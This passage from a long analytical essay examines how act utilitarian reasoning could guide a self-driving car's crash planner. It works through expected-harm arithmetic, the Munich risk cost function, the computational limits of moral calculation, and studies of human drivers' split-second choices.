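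Goodall thinks the probabilities are the hardest part of the formula technically and the severities the hardest part morally. Keeling makes a similar point about the standard theory of choice under risk, which has the same structure but uses utilities instead of harms. He says it is pointless to discuss expected utility until we have settled what utility is. The formula is act utilitarian only if s(x) measures lost welfare and nothing else, so people who reject utilitarianism can use it too. In one of Keeling's cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement, and the car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist and killing him. If harm is all that matters, the car must do it. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake instead, because killing is worse than letting die. An engineer who agreed with him could add a penalty for killing to s(x) without changing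 the rest of the formula.

### The van example in numbers

Suppose the pedestrian has stopped directly in front of the car. If the car brakes in lane (option A), it will certainly hit her, at about 21 km/h on a dry road. If it also steers left (option B), it has a 20% chance of hitting her and a 15% chance of hitting the cyclist. On a scale from 0 (a collision that hurts nobody) to 1 (the greatest possible harm to one person), hitting the pedestrian counts as 0.10 and hitting the cyclist as 0.50. All these figures are illustrative.

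| | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 1 × 0.10 = 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| B: brake and steer left | 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.020 | 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.075 | 0.095 |

Option B wins by 0.005. (Goodall's formula adds up whole outcomes, such as "the car hits both", while the table adds up people. The totals agree because expected values add up even when the events are linked.)

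The ranking reverses if the chance of hitting the cyclist exceeds 16%, and probably no prediction model can reliably distinguish 15% from 17%. But a mistake that small adds little expected harm, because at 17% option B has an expected harm of 0.105, only 0.005 more than braking. If the planner made a larger mistake, estimating 15% when the true chance was 40%, it would choose a manoeuvre with an expected harm of 0.22, more than twice that of braking.

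Suppose the cyclist has a child in a seat behind her that the car's sensors cannot detect. Two people would suffer a harm of 0.50 each, or 1.0 in total. The expected harm of option B would then be 0.02 + 0.15 × 1.0 = 0.17, and braking would clearly be better. This looks like a strong example for the critics, because one subtle fact that the car missed has reversed the right answer.

However, the planner can allow for children it cannot see. If a share q of such cyclists carry a child, the expected harm of option B is 0.095 + 0.075q, which is more than 0.10 when q is above 1/15, or about 7%. The planner should therefore brake on streets where q is above 1/15 and steer on other streets. It will sometimes steer towards a child, but over many such crashes it will do as little harm as the evidence allows. A planner that set q to zero would steer on every street, and would do more harm than necessary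 wherever the true share was above 1/15.

That second planner goes wrong because it is poorly calibrated. A planner is well calibrated if the events it rates at 15% happen about 15% of the time. Unseen facts make a miscalibrated calculation unreliable, but they are not a reason to avoid calculating. They do still increase expected harm. At q = 1/15, a planner that could see the child would brake when the cyclist was carrying one and steer otherwise, with an average expected harm of about 0.095, compared with 0.10 for the planner that cannot see the child. Engineers could estimate q from the fleet's recordings, but they would have much less data on rarer facts, such as what a particular lorry is carrying.

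### Where the harm figures come from

A real planner needs harm figures that come from crash data. Geisslinger and colleagues, who built their planner at the Technical University of Munich, calculate harm in two steps. First they work out the change of velocity that a collision would force on each party, because a sudden change of velocity is what injures people:

Δv = M / (m + M) × √(v² + V² − 2vV cos α)

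The party's own mass and speed are m and v, the other party's are M and V, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which the two approach each other. In a head-on collision, where α is 180°, it equals the sum of their speeds. The fraction determines each party's share of the change in velocity according to mass, with the lighter party having the larger share.

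In the van example, suppose the car has a mass of 1,500 kg, the pedestrian 75 kg, and the cyclist and her bicycle 90 kg together. Hitting the stationary pedestrian at 21 km/h changes her velocity by about 20 km/h and the car's by 1 km/h. If the cyclist is riding at 20 km/h, a head-on collision changes her velocity by about 39 km/h and the car's by a little over 2 km/h. This is why the cyclist's harm is so much higher than the pedestrian's, and why harm to the people in the car barely affects the calculation.

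The second step converts the change of velocity into a harm between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(a − bΔv − c))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays near 0 at low speeds, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near 1. The value of c depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to a US government database of crash reports, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists.

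At town speeds, harm rises steeply with impact speed. On a wet road, the car would hit the pedestrian at 35 km/h instead of 21 km/h, and her velocity would change by 33 km/h. A logistic curve through the two van example figures (0.10 at 20 km/h and 0.50 at 39 km/h) gives a harm of about 0.35 for that change. The impact would be two-thirds faster, and the harm would more than triple. The planner has to revise the probabilities along with the severities, because the car also steers less accurately in the wet. If it revised only the severities, option B would wrongly keep its harm of 0.19, against 0.35 for option A.

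H is the probability that the person suffers an injury of level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (normally fatal). This is a coarse measure of welfare. A broken thigh bone scores 3, so a collision certain to break the cyclist's thigh and one certain to kill her would both have a harm of 1. An ankle injury that causes pain for years may score only 2, in which case it adds nothing to H. The model also leaves out the victim's remaining years of life and her family's grief.

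The chance of a serious injury is still a useful measure for comparing two speeds of impact with the same pedestrian. Faster collisions cause more broken bones and more deaths, so the planner will nearly always rank the two speeds correctly. The measure is less reliable for comparing two different people, because a car passenger and a pedestrian may each have a 30% chance of a serious injury while the pedestrian has a much higher chance of dying.

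### The four terms of the Munich cost function

Multiplying H by the probability of the collision gives each road user's risk on a given trajectory. An act utilitarian planner could add up the risks and stop. Geisslinger and colleagues instead combine four terms, with weights that engineers can adjust:

- The Bayes term is the sum of everyone's risks, divided by the number of road users.
- The equality term is the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over every pair.
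- The maximin term is the worst harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. It comes from John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives priority to the worst-off.
- The responsibility term multiplies each road user's risk by a number from 0 to just under 1 for how far he or she is responsible for the danger, and adds up the results. The planner subtracts this term, so it gives less weight to people who caused the danger.

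The total risk cost is therefore

w₁ × Bayes + w₂ × equality + w₃ × maximin − w₁ × responsibility.

The preprint misprints this formula, repeating the Bayes term at the end where the accompanying text makes clear the responsibility cost should be. As printed, the first and last terms would cancel out, and the planner would ignore total risk. Giving the Bayes and responsibility terms the same weight should ensure that the planner never gains by endangering someone merely because that person is at fault. For this to work, the responsibility term must also be divided by the number of road users, which the preprint's definition omits.

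To assign responsibility, the software works out the area that each road user could physically reach without breaking a traffic rule. Anyone who could reach the place of a collision only by breaking a rule bears some responsibility for it. Drivers who could run into the vehicle ahead bear some too. The software also assigns every motor vehicle a small amount in proportion to its mass, because it brings more danger to the road.

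The van example shows how far apart the terms can be. There are three road users: the pedestrian, the cyclist and the car's occupant, whose risk is close to zero. With equal weights, γ = 1 and nobody responsible, the costs are:

| Term | A: brake in lane | B: brake and steer left |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| Equality | 0.067 | 0.050 |
| Maximin | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Total | 0.200 | 0.582 |

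Option B has the lower total risk and shares it more evenly, yet this planner would choose option A by a wide margin. The maximin term counts the full 0.50 harm to the cyclist, even though the car will probably miss. Engineers can weaken this term by raising γ, but the planner wouldn't steer until γ reached about 5.8. Responsibility also favours option A. Even without the equality and maximin terms, the planner would brake if it considered the pedestrian more than one-sixteenth responsible for stepping out.

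Only the Bayes term is utilitarian. The equality term can favour a trajectory that is worse for everybody. If one trajectory gives three people risks of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and another gives each of them 0.04, the equality term favours the second, which has twice the total risk. The maximin term ignores probability, which expected harm depends on. The responsibility term gives the same broken leg a different weight depending on who caused the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues defend the responsibility term partly on the grounds that pedestrians who know a car will always stop may start walking out in front of it. An act utilitarian can accept that argument, but only as a prediction about behaviour, which might turn out to be false.

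Even the Bayes term has a flaw from a utilitarian point of view, because it divides the total risk by the number of road users, while an act utilitarian would just add up the risks. Geisslinger and colleagues divide so that the weights keep their meaning in scenes of any size. This doesn't affect the choice between A and B, since the same three people appear in both. But in normal driving the planner also weighs risk against travel time and comfort. If the only other road user is a cyclist, it divides her risk by two. If it has also detected eight cars that are in no danger, it divides her risk by ten, and as far as this term goes it will accept five times as much risk to her for the same saving in time.

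The planner sets a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed it, the car may not overtake, because it can stay behind them. To check its own occupants' risk against this cap, the planner combines the possible collisions with different road users by multiplying the chances of avoiding each one. An act utilitarian would have no fixed cap and would compare the risk of overtaking with the value of the time saved. The difference mostly disappears in an emergency because, when no trajectory is below the cap, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and minimises the risk cost alone.

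### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran three planners through 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, an open collection of traffic scenes. Some were recordings of real traffic, and others were dangerous situations that researchers had written by hand. The scenarios covered cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. One planner used the ethical cost function, a "selfish" planner minimised only the car's own risk, and a "standard" planner ignored risk.

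Since most risks were close to zero, the team compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that took risk into account reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner exposed its car's occupants to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but put other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at significantly less risk.

These risks are the software's own estimates, so a planner designed to minimise them should score well on them. The harm from collisions that happened in the simulation is better evidence. By that measure, the ethical and selfish planners did similar amounts of harm to people outside the car. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of collisions.

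The test was also limited because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so a cyclist would ride into a swerving car without braking. For this reason, the team left responsibility out of the test. They weighted the remaining principles equally as an example and say that society should choose the actual weights. The model included only uncertainty about where other people would go, although errors in detection and control also cause crashes. The test therefore gives some evidence that software can compare harms across thousands of varied scenes, but very little evidence about how many injuries it would prevent.

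Wei and Wang's version of this planner lowered total harm but raised the harm to pedestrians and cyclists. They propose adjusting the weights to correct this rise. An act utilitarian would see no need for the correction if the harm figures were accurate, because which group bears the harm doesn't matter in itself.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, reused the Munich planner's harm equations and three of its four terms as a penalty while training a driving program by trial and error. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the Munich planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot, for example, may correctly calculate that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver is unaware of it until the car appears in front of him.

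Their planner therefore estimates how uncertain each road user is about what the car will do, and calculates a separate risk from that person's perspective. They tested it in 683 CommonRoad scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. An egoistic version minimised the car's risk, an altruistic version minimised everyone else's, and a collective version minimised the average of the two. In one scenario, the egoistic car turned left in front of an approaching vehicle, while the altruistic and collective cars waited for it to pass. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic version produced the most total risk, because it reduced the risk to others only a little more than the collective version did and put the car in much greater danger.

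The collective version is the closest of the three to act utilitarianism, which counts the passenger as one person among others. But given the car's evidence, a collision has only one probability, whatever the other driver knows. His ignorance matters to an act utilitarian because he may be frightened or react badly, and a good prediction model should already include his likely reaction. The Munich planner uses a mass ratio and a separate curve for pedestrians and cyclists to account for differences in how badly a collision affects each side, although Tolksdorf and colleagues say it ignores these differences. In their simulation, they set the levels of uncertainty by hand and again used road users who did not react.

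They also report a 2023 objection by Kirchmair and Paulo that some of the Munich planner's principles may directly conflict in certain scenarios. The van example is one such scenario. An act utilitarian planner avoids this problem because it has only one principle, but it can produce results most people find perverse.

### The helmet problem

Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one of them is wearing a helmet. The helmeted rider will probably suffer less, so a car that minimises harm steers towards him. If it had to hit one of two cars, it would hit the one with the better safety rating. Goodall points out that this targets people who paid for safety. If the car measured harm in dollars, using insurers' damage estimates, it would also hit the cheaper of two cars.

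Goodall also considers personal characteristics, citing Leonard Evans's analysis of fatal crashes in the United States. When two cars collide, a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one. A car that could recognise faces might therefore steer towards young, sober men. Goodall expects many people to find this disturbing.

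Act utilitarians can reply that if riders learn that cars steer towards people wearing helmets, some will stop wearing them and more will die. Those deaths are consequences too, so a calculation that favours hitting the helmeted rider leaves them out.

It is unclear whether a car could account for the incentive to ride without a helmet when choosing which of two riders to hit. Suppose, for illustration, that a collision would do a harm of 0.3 to the rider with a helmet and 0.5 to the one without. Hitting the helmeted rider then saves 0.2 compared with hitting the other. If a rider has a 0.2% chance of such a collision each year, giving up his helmet for ten years adds 10 × 0.002 × 0.2 = 0.004 to his expected harm. The bad incentive therefore outweighs the saving only if this one crash persuades more than 50 riders to give up their helmets for that long.

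A single crash would almost certainly not discourage riders from wearing helmets. Most crashes get little attention, and few people would find out why the car had steered as it did. If the manufacturer had published its policy, riders would respond to the policy, and one more crash would hardly affect them. A calculation about a single crash would therefore include almost no effect on incentives, and the car would still steer towards the rider with the helmet. The harm raised in the reply is real, but it belongs in a calculation about the policy.

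The incentive matters again when engineers choose the software for the whole fleet. This choice is also an act, and its consequences include how riders respond once they learn how the cars behave. Act utilitarian engineers might well leave helmets out of the planner's inputs and assign both riders the average harm of 0.4. They would accept slightly worse results in a few crashes so that riders kept wearing helmets. Alternatively, they could add a fixed penalty for hitting a helmeted rider, large enough to cancel the 0.2. Both methods are easy to program, but it is hard to find out how many riders would change their behaviour, since no fleet has openly adopted such a policy.

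The reply doesn't extend to age or sex, because nobody changes either in response to how cars steer. For these traits, an act utilitarian can only check that the calculation counts the right things. The unit in which engineers measure harm can determine whom the car hits. A 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, but has roughly 15 years left to live, compared with about 60. The collision is therefore worse for the older driver by three to one if harm is measured in deaths, but worse for the younger driver by four to three if it is measured in expected years of life lost.

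### Do lives and injuries share one scale?

Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately do not say whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for life. But their planner counts every injury of level 3 or above as the same harm, so it treats death, paralysis and a broken thigh as equally bad. Any planner that multiplies and adds must give every injury some weight, so leaving the question open in practice means choosing equal weights.

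Other institutions have chosen weights openly. In its guidance on the value of preventing a death, the US Department of Transportation counts a serious injury (level 3) as 0.105 of a death and a critical one (level 5) as 0.593. Health economists get such weights by asking people what risk of death they would accept to avoid some condition. Someone who would accept a risk of up to 20% to avoid paralysis treats paralysis as a fifth as bad as death. Goodall calls the reduction to one number "problematic", but he still thinks a car needs some such guidance and suggests starting from the values doctors use to allocate organs for transplant.

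More fundamentally, philosophers doubt that all harms can be weighed exactly against each other. Joseph Raz described a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose neither a certain broken leg nor a 1% chance of death seems worse than the other. If they were exactly equal, adding a bruise to the broken leg would make it worse than the 1% chance of death. For many people it doesn't, so neither harm is worse, but they aren't equal either. If Raz is right, then in some crashes there is no fact about which manoeuvre does less harm. This would be a problem for act utilitarianism itself, which assumes that welfare can be added up, and a faster or better informed computer couldn't solve it.

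A planner could rank harms instead of setting exchange rates between them. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a planner that compares trajectories by rules in order of priority. If the trajectory it chooses is riskier than an alternative under one rule, it must be less risky under another rule of no lower priority, so an investigator can see afterwards what justified the choice. But strict priority also has absurd results. If preventing deaths ranks above preventing broken bones, the car should break any number of legs to reduce somebody's chance of dying by one in a million. Few people live by such a ranking, since everyone who drives to a restaurant accepts a small chance of death for a meal.

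In practice a planner may not need to know exactly how much worse one harm is than another. In the van example, steering cuts the chance of hitting the pedestrian by 0.80 and adds a 0.15 chance of hitting the cyclist, so it is better as long as hitting the cyclist is less than about 5.3 times as bad as hitting the pedestrian (0.80 divided by 0.15). The illustrative harms put the ratio at 5, which is why the result was so close. If reasonable people would accept any ratio between 3 and 8, the calculation cannot settle this case. But if the chance of hitting the cyclist were 0.05, steering would be better at every ratio in that range, and if it were 0.40, braking would be.

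## Choosing before the time runs out

Comparing options A and B took three multiplications and one addition, which a processor finishes in a few billionths of a second. So if a car runs out of time, either the real scene needs far more arithmetic, or the crash comes before even a short calculation can help. A faster processor helps much more when the crash comes too soon than when the scene needs too much arithmetic. If each extra road user multiplies the number of cases by four, a processor four times as fast can handle only one more road user in the same time.

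### How the work grows

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how many steps a computer needs to follow different moral theories. Counting steps instead of seconds makes the results largely independent of the machine. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size n, such as n or n². A problem is intractable if the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ or n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n).

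Stenseke starts with an easy case where the computer can look up the value of any act's outcome in one step. To find the best of n acts, it goes through the list once, keeping track of the best so far, so twice as many acts take twice as long. If the agent can do up to two of the acts, there are roughly n² plans to check, which is still tractable. The problem gets much harder when a plan can contain any number of acts. Two acts together can have a result that neither has alone, as when braking and steering at once makes a car skid, so the computer has to check every combination.

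| Acts available | Plans if order doesn't matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Stenseke's own illustration is a salad bar. At a billion combinations per second, finding the best salad from 50 ingredients would take 13 days. With 60 ingredients it would take about 37 years. (Stenseke writes 37 billion years, which is a slip.)

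A trajectory is also a sequence of many small acts. Suppose that every tenth of a second the car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, and can steer left, right or straight on. That gives nine possible commands at each step, and 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences in one second. Planners avoid checking them all by sampling a limited number of smooth curves, so the problem is again to pick the best item from a list. The best possible trajectory may not be on the list, but a curve a few centimetres to one side of it will usually have nearly the same expected harm.

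### Uncertain causes and hidden states

A real car has to predict outcomes because it can't look them up. It can use a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each uncertain fact to the facts that directly affect it and gives the probabilities for each link. In the van example, whether the pedestrian has seen the car affects whether she freezes, which may affect whether the cyclist brakes.

Calculating an exact probability in such a network is NP-hard in general, so no method can do it in polynomial time for every network, assuming P ≠ NP, a conjecture that almost all computer scientists accept. Guaranteeing a close approximation for every network is also NP-hard. But the time needed depends heavily on the network's shape. In a simple chain, where each fact depends only on the one before it, the time grows as nv², where n is the number of facts and v is the number of values each can take.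 A chain of 100 facts with four values each needs only about 1,600 steps.

Hidden states make planning harder. Finding the best plan for a POMDP, the model in which the car assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, is PSPACE-complete for a fixed number of steps, which probably makes it harder than NP-complete problems. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Planning is this hard because a complete plan must include a response to every possible series of observations. If a sensor gives one of two readings every tenth of a second, there are 1,024 possible series in one second and more than a million in two.

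Many planners avoid this by choosing a trajectory, following it for one time step and planning again. This saves a lot of computation, but it leaves out the benefit of a manoeuvre that allows time for another reading. When the pedestrian was equally likely to freeze or run on, steering at once had a 49% chance of hitting her. If the car could first brake straight ahead for a moment, detect whether she leaned forward and then choose, the chance would fall to about 47%, provided the swerve still worked as well after the delay. Engineers can recover some of that benefit by adding a third option, "brake now and decide at the next reading".

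From these results, and similar ones about logic, strategy and learning, Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". His conclusion also covers duty-based ethics and virtue ethics, since most of the problems he takes from them are intractable too. He does cite one comparison that favours duties, in which Lindner and colleagues found that checking a plan against a list of forbidden acts takes time proportional to the plan's length, while the utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete. But the faster check works only if the machine already knows which acts fall under which duty, and on a road that takes perception and prediction too.

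### A million joint futures

Crowded streets seem to cause the same rapid growth in the number of possible futures. Suppose each road user might do one of four things, such as stop, carry on, swerve left or swerve right. Five road users could then act in 4⁵ = 1,024 different combinations, and ten could act in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576.

Suppose also that the planner has 300 trajectories and checks each one at 30 moments against every joint future. If each check takes 100 operations and the processor does a billion operations a second, checking a scene with ten road users takes about 16 minutes.

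An act utilitarian planner can add up the harm person by person, as in the van example, so it needs only the chance that each trajectory hits each person, not the joint futures. With ten people and four behaviours each, it checks 40 cases instead of 1,048,576, which takes 36 milliseconds instead of 16 minutes.

This shortcut assumes that the planner already has the four probabilities for each person. If the cyclist might swerve because the pedestrian runs, the cyclist's probabilities depend on the pedestrian's, and in the worst case the planner has to consider every combination again to work them out. On most streets people react mainly to one or two neighbours, so the network is more like Stenseke's chain than his hardest cases. A collision that sets off others is more difficult, because the harm to each person then depends on who has already hit whom.

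### What the worst case leaves open

A hardness result rules out a method that is both fast and exact on every possible input, but the inputs a car encounters may not be among the hard ones. Stenseke acknowledges that small cases stay easy and that some NP-hard problems become manageable when one part of the input stays small. He adds that a complexity analysis offers little insight into a self-driving car's moral competence unless it accounts for what that particular car can do.

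Stenseke mostly analyses exact solutions, partly because anyone who accepts an approximation has to say how close is close enough. For a car, engineers can measure closeness as regret, the expected harm of the chosen manoeuvre minus that of the best one available. In the version of the van example where steering beat braking by 0.005, a planner that braked would have a regret of only 0.005. In theory, an approximate method can also have large regret, and Stenseke is right that some problems allow no good guarantee against this. Engineers would then have to measure typical regret by comparing the car's choices with those of a planner that has hours to work on the same scenes.

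Human drivers face the same limits, at least if human thinking is a kind of computation. No driver sums over a million joint futures. The impossibility result therefore counts against a manufacturer's promise that its cars will always find the least harmful manoeuvre, but it gives no reason to prefer a human driver.

### What a tenth of a second costs

In the van example, the car has 14 m to stop and travels at 13.9 m/s until the brakes engage. On a dry road, the brakes then slow it by 8 m/s every second.

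| Delay before the brakes engage | Distance covered at full speed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.4 m | Stops about half a metre short |
| 0.3 s | 4.2 m | 21 km/h |
| 0.4 s | 5.6 m | 27 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 32 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 13.9 m | about 50 km/h |

For example, with a delay of 0.4 seconds, the car has 8.4 m left to brake. The square of its speed falls by 2 × 8 × 8.4, from 193 to about 58, so the car is still moving at 7.6 m/s, or 27 km/h, at the end of that distance.

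The earlier calculations used a delay of 0.3 seconds for the brakes alone. If the planner took 0.1 seconds to decide before sending the brake command, the total delay would rise to 0.4 seconds, and the pedestrian's expected harm if the car stayed in its lane would rise from 0.10 to about 0.18. A decision that took 0.7 seconds would be useless, because the car would reach her as the brakes engaged.

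A tenth of a second is a realistic length for one planning cycle. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, plans ten times a second by default. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023) reports roughly 90 milliseconds per plan for the planner that won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which tests planners on recorded city driving. The planner compared only 15 candidate trajectories but simulated each several seconds ahead.

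Perception also takes time. Many rotating lidars turn ten times a second, so a pedestrian may be in the open for up to a tenth of a second before the laser reaches her. If perception and planning took a tenth of a second each and the car did nothing in the meantime, it would hit her at 32 km/h.

The 2,000 simulated scenarios that Geisslinger and colleagues used provide little evidence about whether a planner can choose in time, because a simulation can pause the traffic until the planner finishes. They did intend their harm formula to give an estimate that a car could calculate quickly while driving.

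### Braking while the planner keeps computing

Computing time appears so harmful in the table only because the car does nothing else while it computes. Options A and B both begin with braking, so the car can send the brake command as soon as the pedestrian appears and compare the two during the 0.3 seconds before the brakes engage. That is enough time for about three planning cycles, and the comparison doesn't delay braking.

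The planner can keep comparing A and B after the brakes engage, until it is too late to steer. If the tyres can switch all their grip from braking to steering, and the steering responds at once, moving 1.6 m to the left at 8 m/s² takes about 0.63 seconds. A car that starts braking 0.3 seconds after the pedestrian steps out must therefore start steering by about 0.42 seconds to move that far before it reaches her. This gives the planner roughly four-tenths of a second, less any lag in the steering, to choose between A and B before the car can only brake.

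Uber's test car in Tempe did the opposite, since it held back hard braking during its one-second wait. A car that may be facing a false alarm can instead start with gentle braking, which is easy to reverse, and brake harder as the evidence that someone is there gets stronger.

For this to work, the planner must have a usable answer whenever time runs out. Computer scientists call a method with this property an anytime algorithm, a term that Dean and Boddy introduced in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988). The simplest version works like this:

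1. Start with a safe default, such as braking in lane.
2. Score the most promising alternative, which is often the best trajectory from the previous cycle with small changes.
3. If it has a lower expected harm than the current choice, replace the current choice with it.
4. Repeat until the deadline, then carry out the current choice.

Stenseke's search through a list of acts is nearly an anytime algorithm already, because it keeps track of the best act so far and still has that act if it is stopped early. The order of the list matters, though, because a planner that checked all the swerves last would brake in lane whenever an emergency cut the search short before it reached them.

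The validity levels in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner prevent a different failure, in which every trajectory risks a collision and the planner is not allowed to carry out any of them.

Anytime methods guarantee an answer, but not a good one. If the deadline comes early and the default is poor, regret may be high. For instance, braking in lane may be a bad default on an icy road, so the planner would need to have chosen a better one before the emergency began. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek et al., 2020) describes software that prepares in this way by keeping a fail-safe trajectory ready during normal driving. The car can follow that trajectory if it can't verify its next plan in time.

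### Counting the cost of thinking

How long should the planner go on looking for something better? Eric Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), argued that a computer should treat this as a decision like any other and weigh the benefit of further reasoning against the cost of delay. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). In terms of harm, the value of a further computation is

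(expected harm of the current choice) − (expected harm of the choice after computing) − (harm added by the delay).

The planner should continue while the value of further computation is above zero. Computation that can't change the choice has no value, however much it improves the estimates. For example, if steering is clearly worse than braking, it doesn't matter exactly how much worse.

Suppose the planner in the van example estimates a 15% chance of hitting the cyclist. Running its prediction model for another tenth of a second would show whether the chance is 5% or 25%, which now seem equally likely. At 5%, steering has an expected harm of 0.045. At 25%, steering has an expected harm of 0.145, so the car should brake in lane instead, which has an expected harm of 0.100. The average expected harm with the better estimate is about 0.07, compared with 0.095 for steering on the present estimate.

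| What the car does | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Steers at once on the present estimate | 0.095 |
| Computes for 0.1 s, then brakes or steers | about 0.13 |
| Brakes at once, computes for 0.1 s, then chooses | about 0.07 |

The middle row is higher because the delay raises the speed of every possible collision. The last row assumes that steering works just as well a tenth of a second later. The computation therefore helps if the car brakes while computing, but does harm if the car waits for the result before braking.

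An act utilitarian has good reason to accept this way of deciding when to stop calculating. Calculating is one of the car's acts, so the theory judges it by its effects, which can include a collision at higher speed because the car responded later. A planner that kept searching for the perfect manoeuvre until the car hit the pedestrian would do badly by that standard.

Working out whether to calculate is itself a calculation, which threatens a regress that Bales discussed for human agents. Russell and Wefald deal with this by approximation. Their method considers only the next small step of computation and estimates its value with little computation, as if the computer had to act straight afterwards. The method can stop too early when two steps would be worthwhile together but neither would be alone. Engineers can instead fix the time limit in advance, after testing several limits in simulation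 to find the one that leads to the least harm.

### How quickly human drivers choose

Most human drivers would not have started to brake in the van example. Marc Green's *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000) reviewed studies of braking and found that reaction times depend mainly on what the driver expects. Drivers who know exactly when and where a signal will appear can get a foot to the brake in about 0.7 seconds. Drivers take about 1.25 seconds for something common but unexpected, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds for a real surprise, such as an object moving suddenly into their path.

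The car in the van example reaches the pedestrian in one second, so a surprised driver hits her at 50 km/h before touching the brake pedal. Even a driver who was expecting her would reach her at about the moment the brakes engaged, if the brakes took the same 0.3 seconds to engage.

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, studied what people choose when they have slightly longer. They put 105 people, mostly students or visitors to a philosophy conference, in the driving seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. Obstacles appeared out of fog in both lanes, or sometimes in only one. They included objects, animals, individual people and groups. Participants chose a lane with the arrow keys. They had four seconds to decide in one set of nine trials and one second in another.

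Trials with an empty lane give a simple measure of error, since nobody has a good reason to hit the only obstacle on the road. Participants hit it in 2.8% of these trials when they had four seconds to decide and in 12.0% when they had one second. They made these mistakes by pressing the wrong key or changing lane when they should have stayed, not because the choice was morally difficult.

Time pressure also made their moral choices less consistent. The researchers gave each obstacle a number, its "value of life", and predicted that people would spare the one with the higher value. This model predicted about 92% of choices correctly when people had four seconds to decide, but only about 81% when they had one second. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that people are badly equipped to make moral decisions quickly and that an algorithm's choice can be much better than a human's under high time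 pressure.

The results support the first part of that conclusion better than the second. No algorithm drove the car in the study, so it can't show that one would have chosen well. Sütfeld and colleagues also say they can't tell whether people's moral preferences really became less definite or whether the extra slips explain the whole difference. The set-up was also artificial. The car had no brakes, and the participants steered with a keyboard and knew that a choice was coming in every trial. Knowing this probably made them perform better than real drivers would, since a real driver gets no warning.

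A simpler model did just as well as the one with a separate number for every obstacle. It sorted obstacles into five categories (empty lane, objects, animals, individual people, and groups) and predicted 91% of the four-second choices. In this study, finer distinctions such as a person's age did not measurably improve the predictions. Human drivers may therefore not act on the subtle moral facts that critics say a computer would miss. However, the study had only a few trials for each pair of obstacles, and a larger one might find an effect of age.

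Faulhaber and colleagues (2019), in *Human Decisions in Moral Dilemmas are Largely Described by Utilitarianism*, used a similar design with two lanes and no way to avoid both obstacles. They varied the ages of the virtual people and the sizes of the groups, and included cases with pavements and cases in which drivers could sacrifice themselves. On the whole, participants spared as many people as they could, and the other factors had limited influence. Sütfeld and colleagues mention an earlier trolley experiment in which people had 2.5 seconds to react and saved the group in 96% of the trials that set one person against many.

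Other driving studies found far fewer utilitarian choices. *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas* cites one by Samuel and colleagues (2020) in which drivers had about two seconds, and only 43% made the utilitarian choice while 57% did nothing. In a simulator study by Pradhan and colleagues (2019), 43.75% made the utilitarian choice. The paper suggests that the drivers may not have taken in the scene fully, or may have reacted by reflex, for example by turning right. When a study uses only one scenario, such a reflex can look like a moral preference, because drivers who turn right by reflex will appear utilitarian only if turning right happens to kill fewer people.

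*How does the method change what we measure?* compared virtual reality with written questionnaires about traffic dilemmas and found only minor shifts in people's choices, so the headsets probably don't explain the disagreement. Differences in time, warning and layout seem more likely explanations, though the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

Even when people did spare the larger group, they were comparing numbers of people they were certain to hit. They didn't have to weigh a 20% chance of hitting a pedestrian against a 15% chance of hitting a cyclist, as the planner must. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that human drivers act mainly on instinct and don't calculate risks this way. If so, McDermid was right and the German Ethics Commission was wrong about how much judgement a responsible driver can exercise in the last second.

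Good drivers do most of their judging before an emergency, such as when they slow down to pass a parked van. An experiment that begins when two obstacles appear out of the fog can't measure that skill. A driver who has it may never need to choose between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a cyclist.

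## Replacing case-by-case judgement with a few rules

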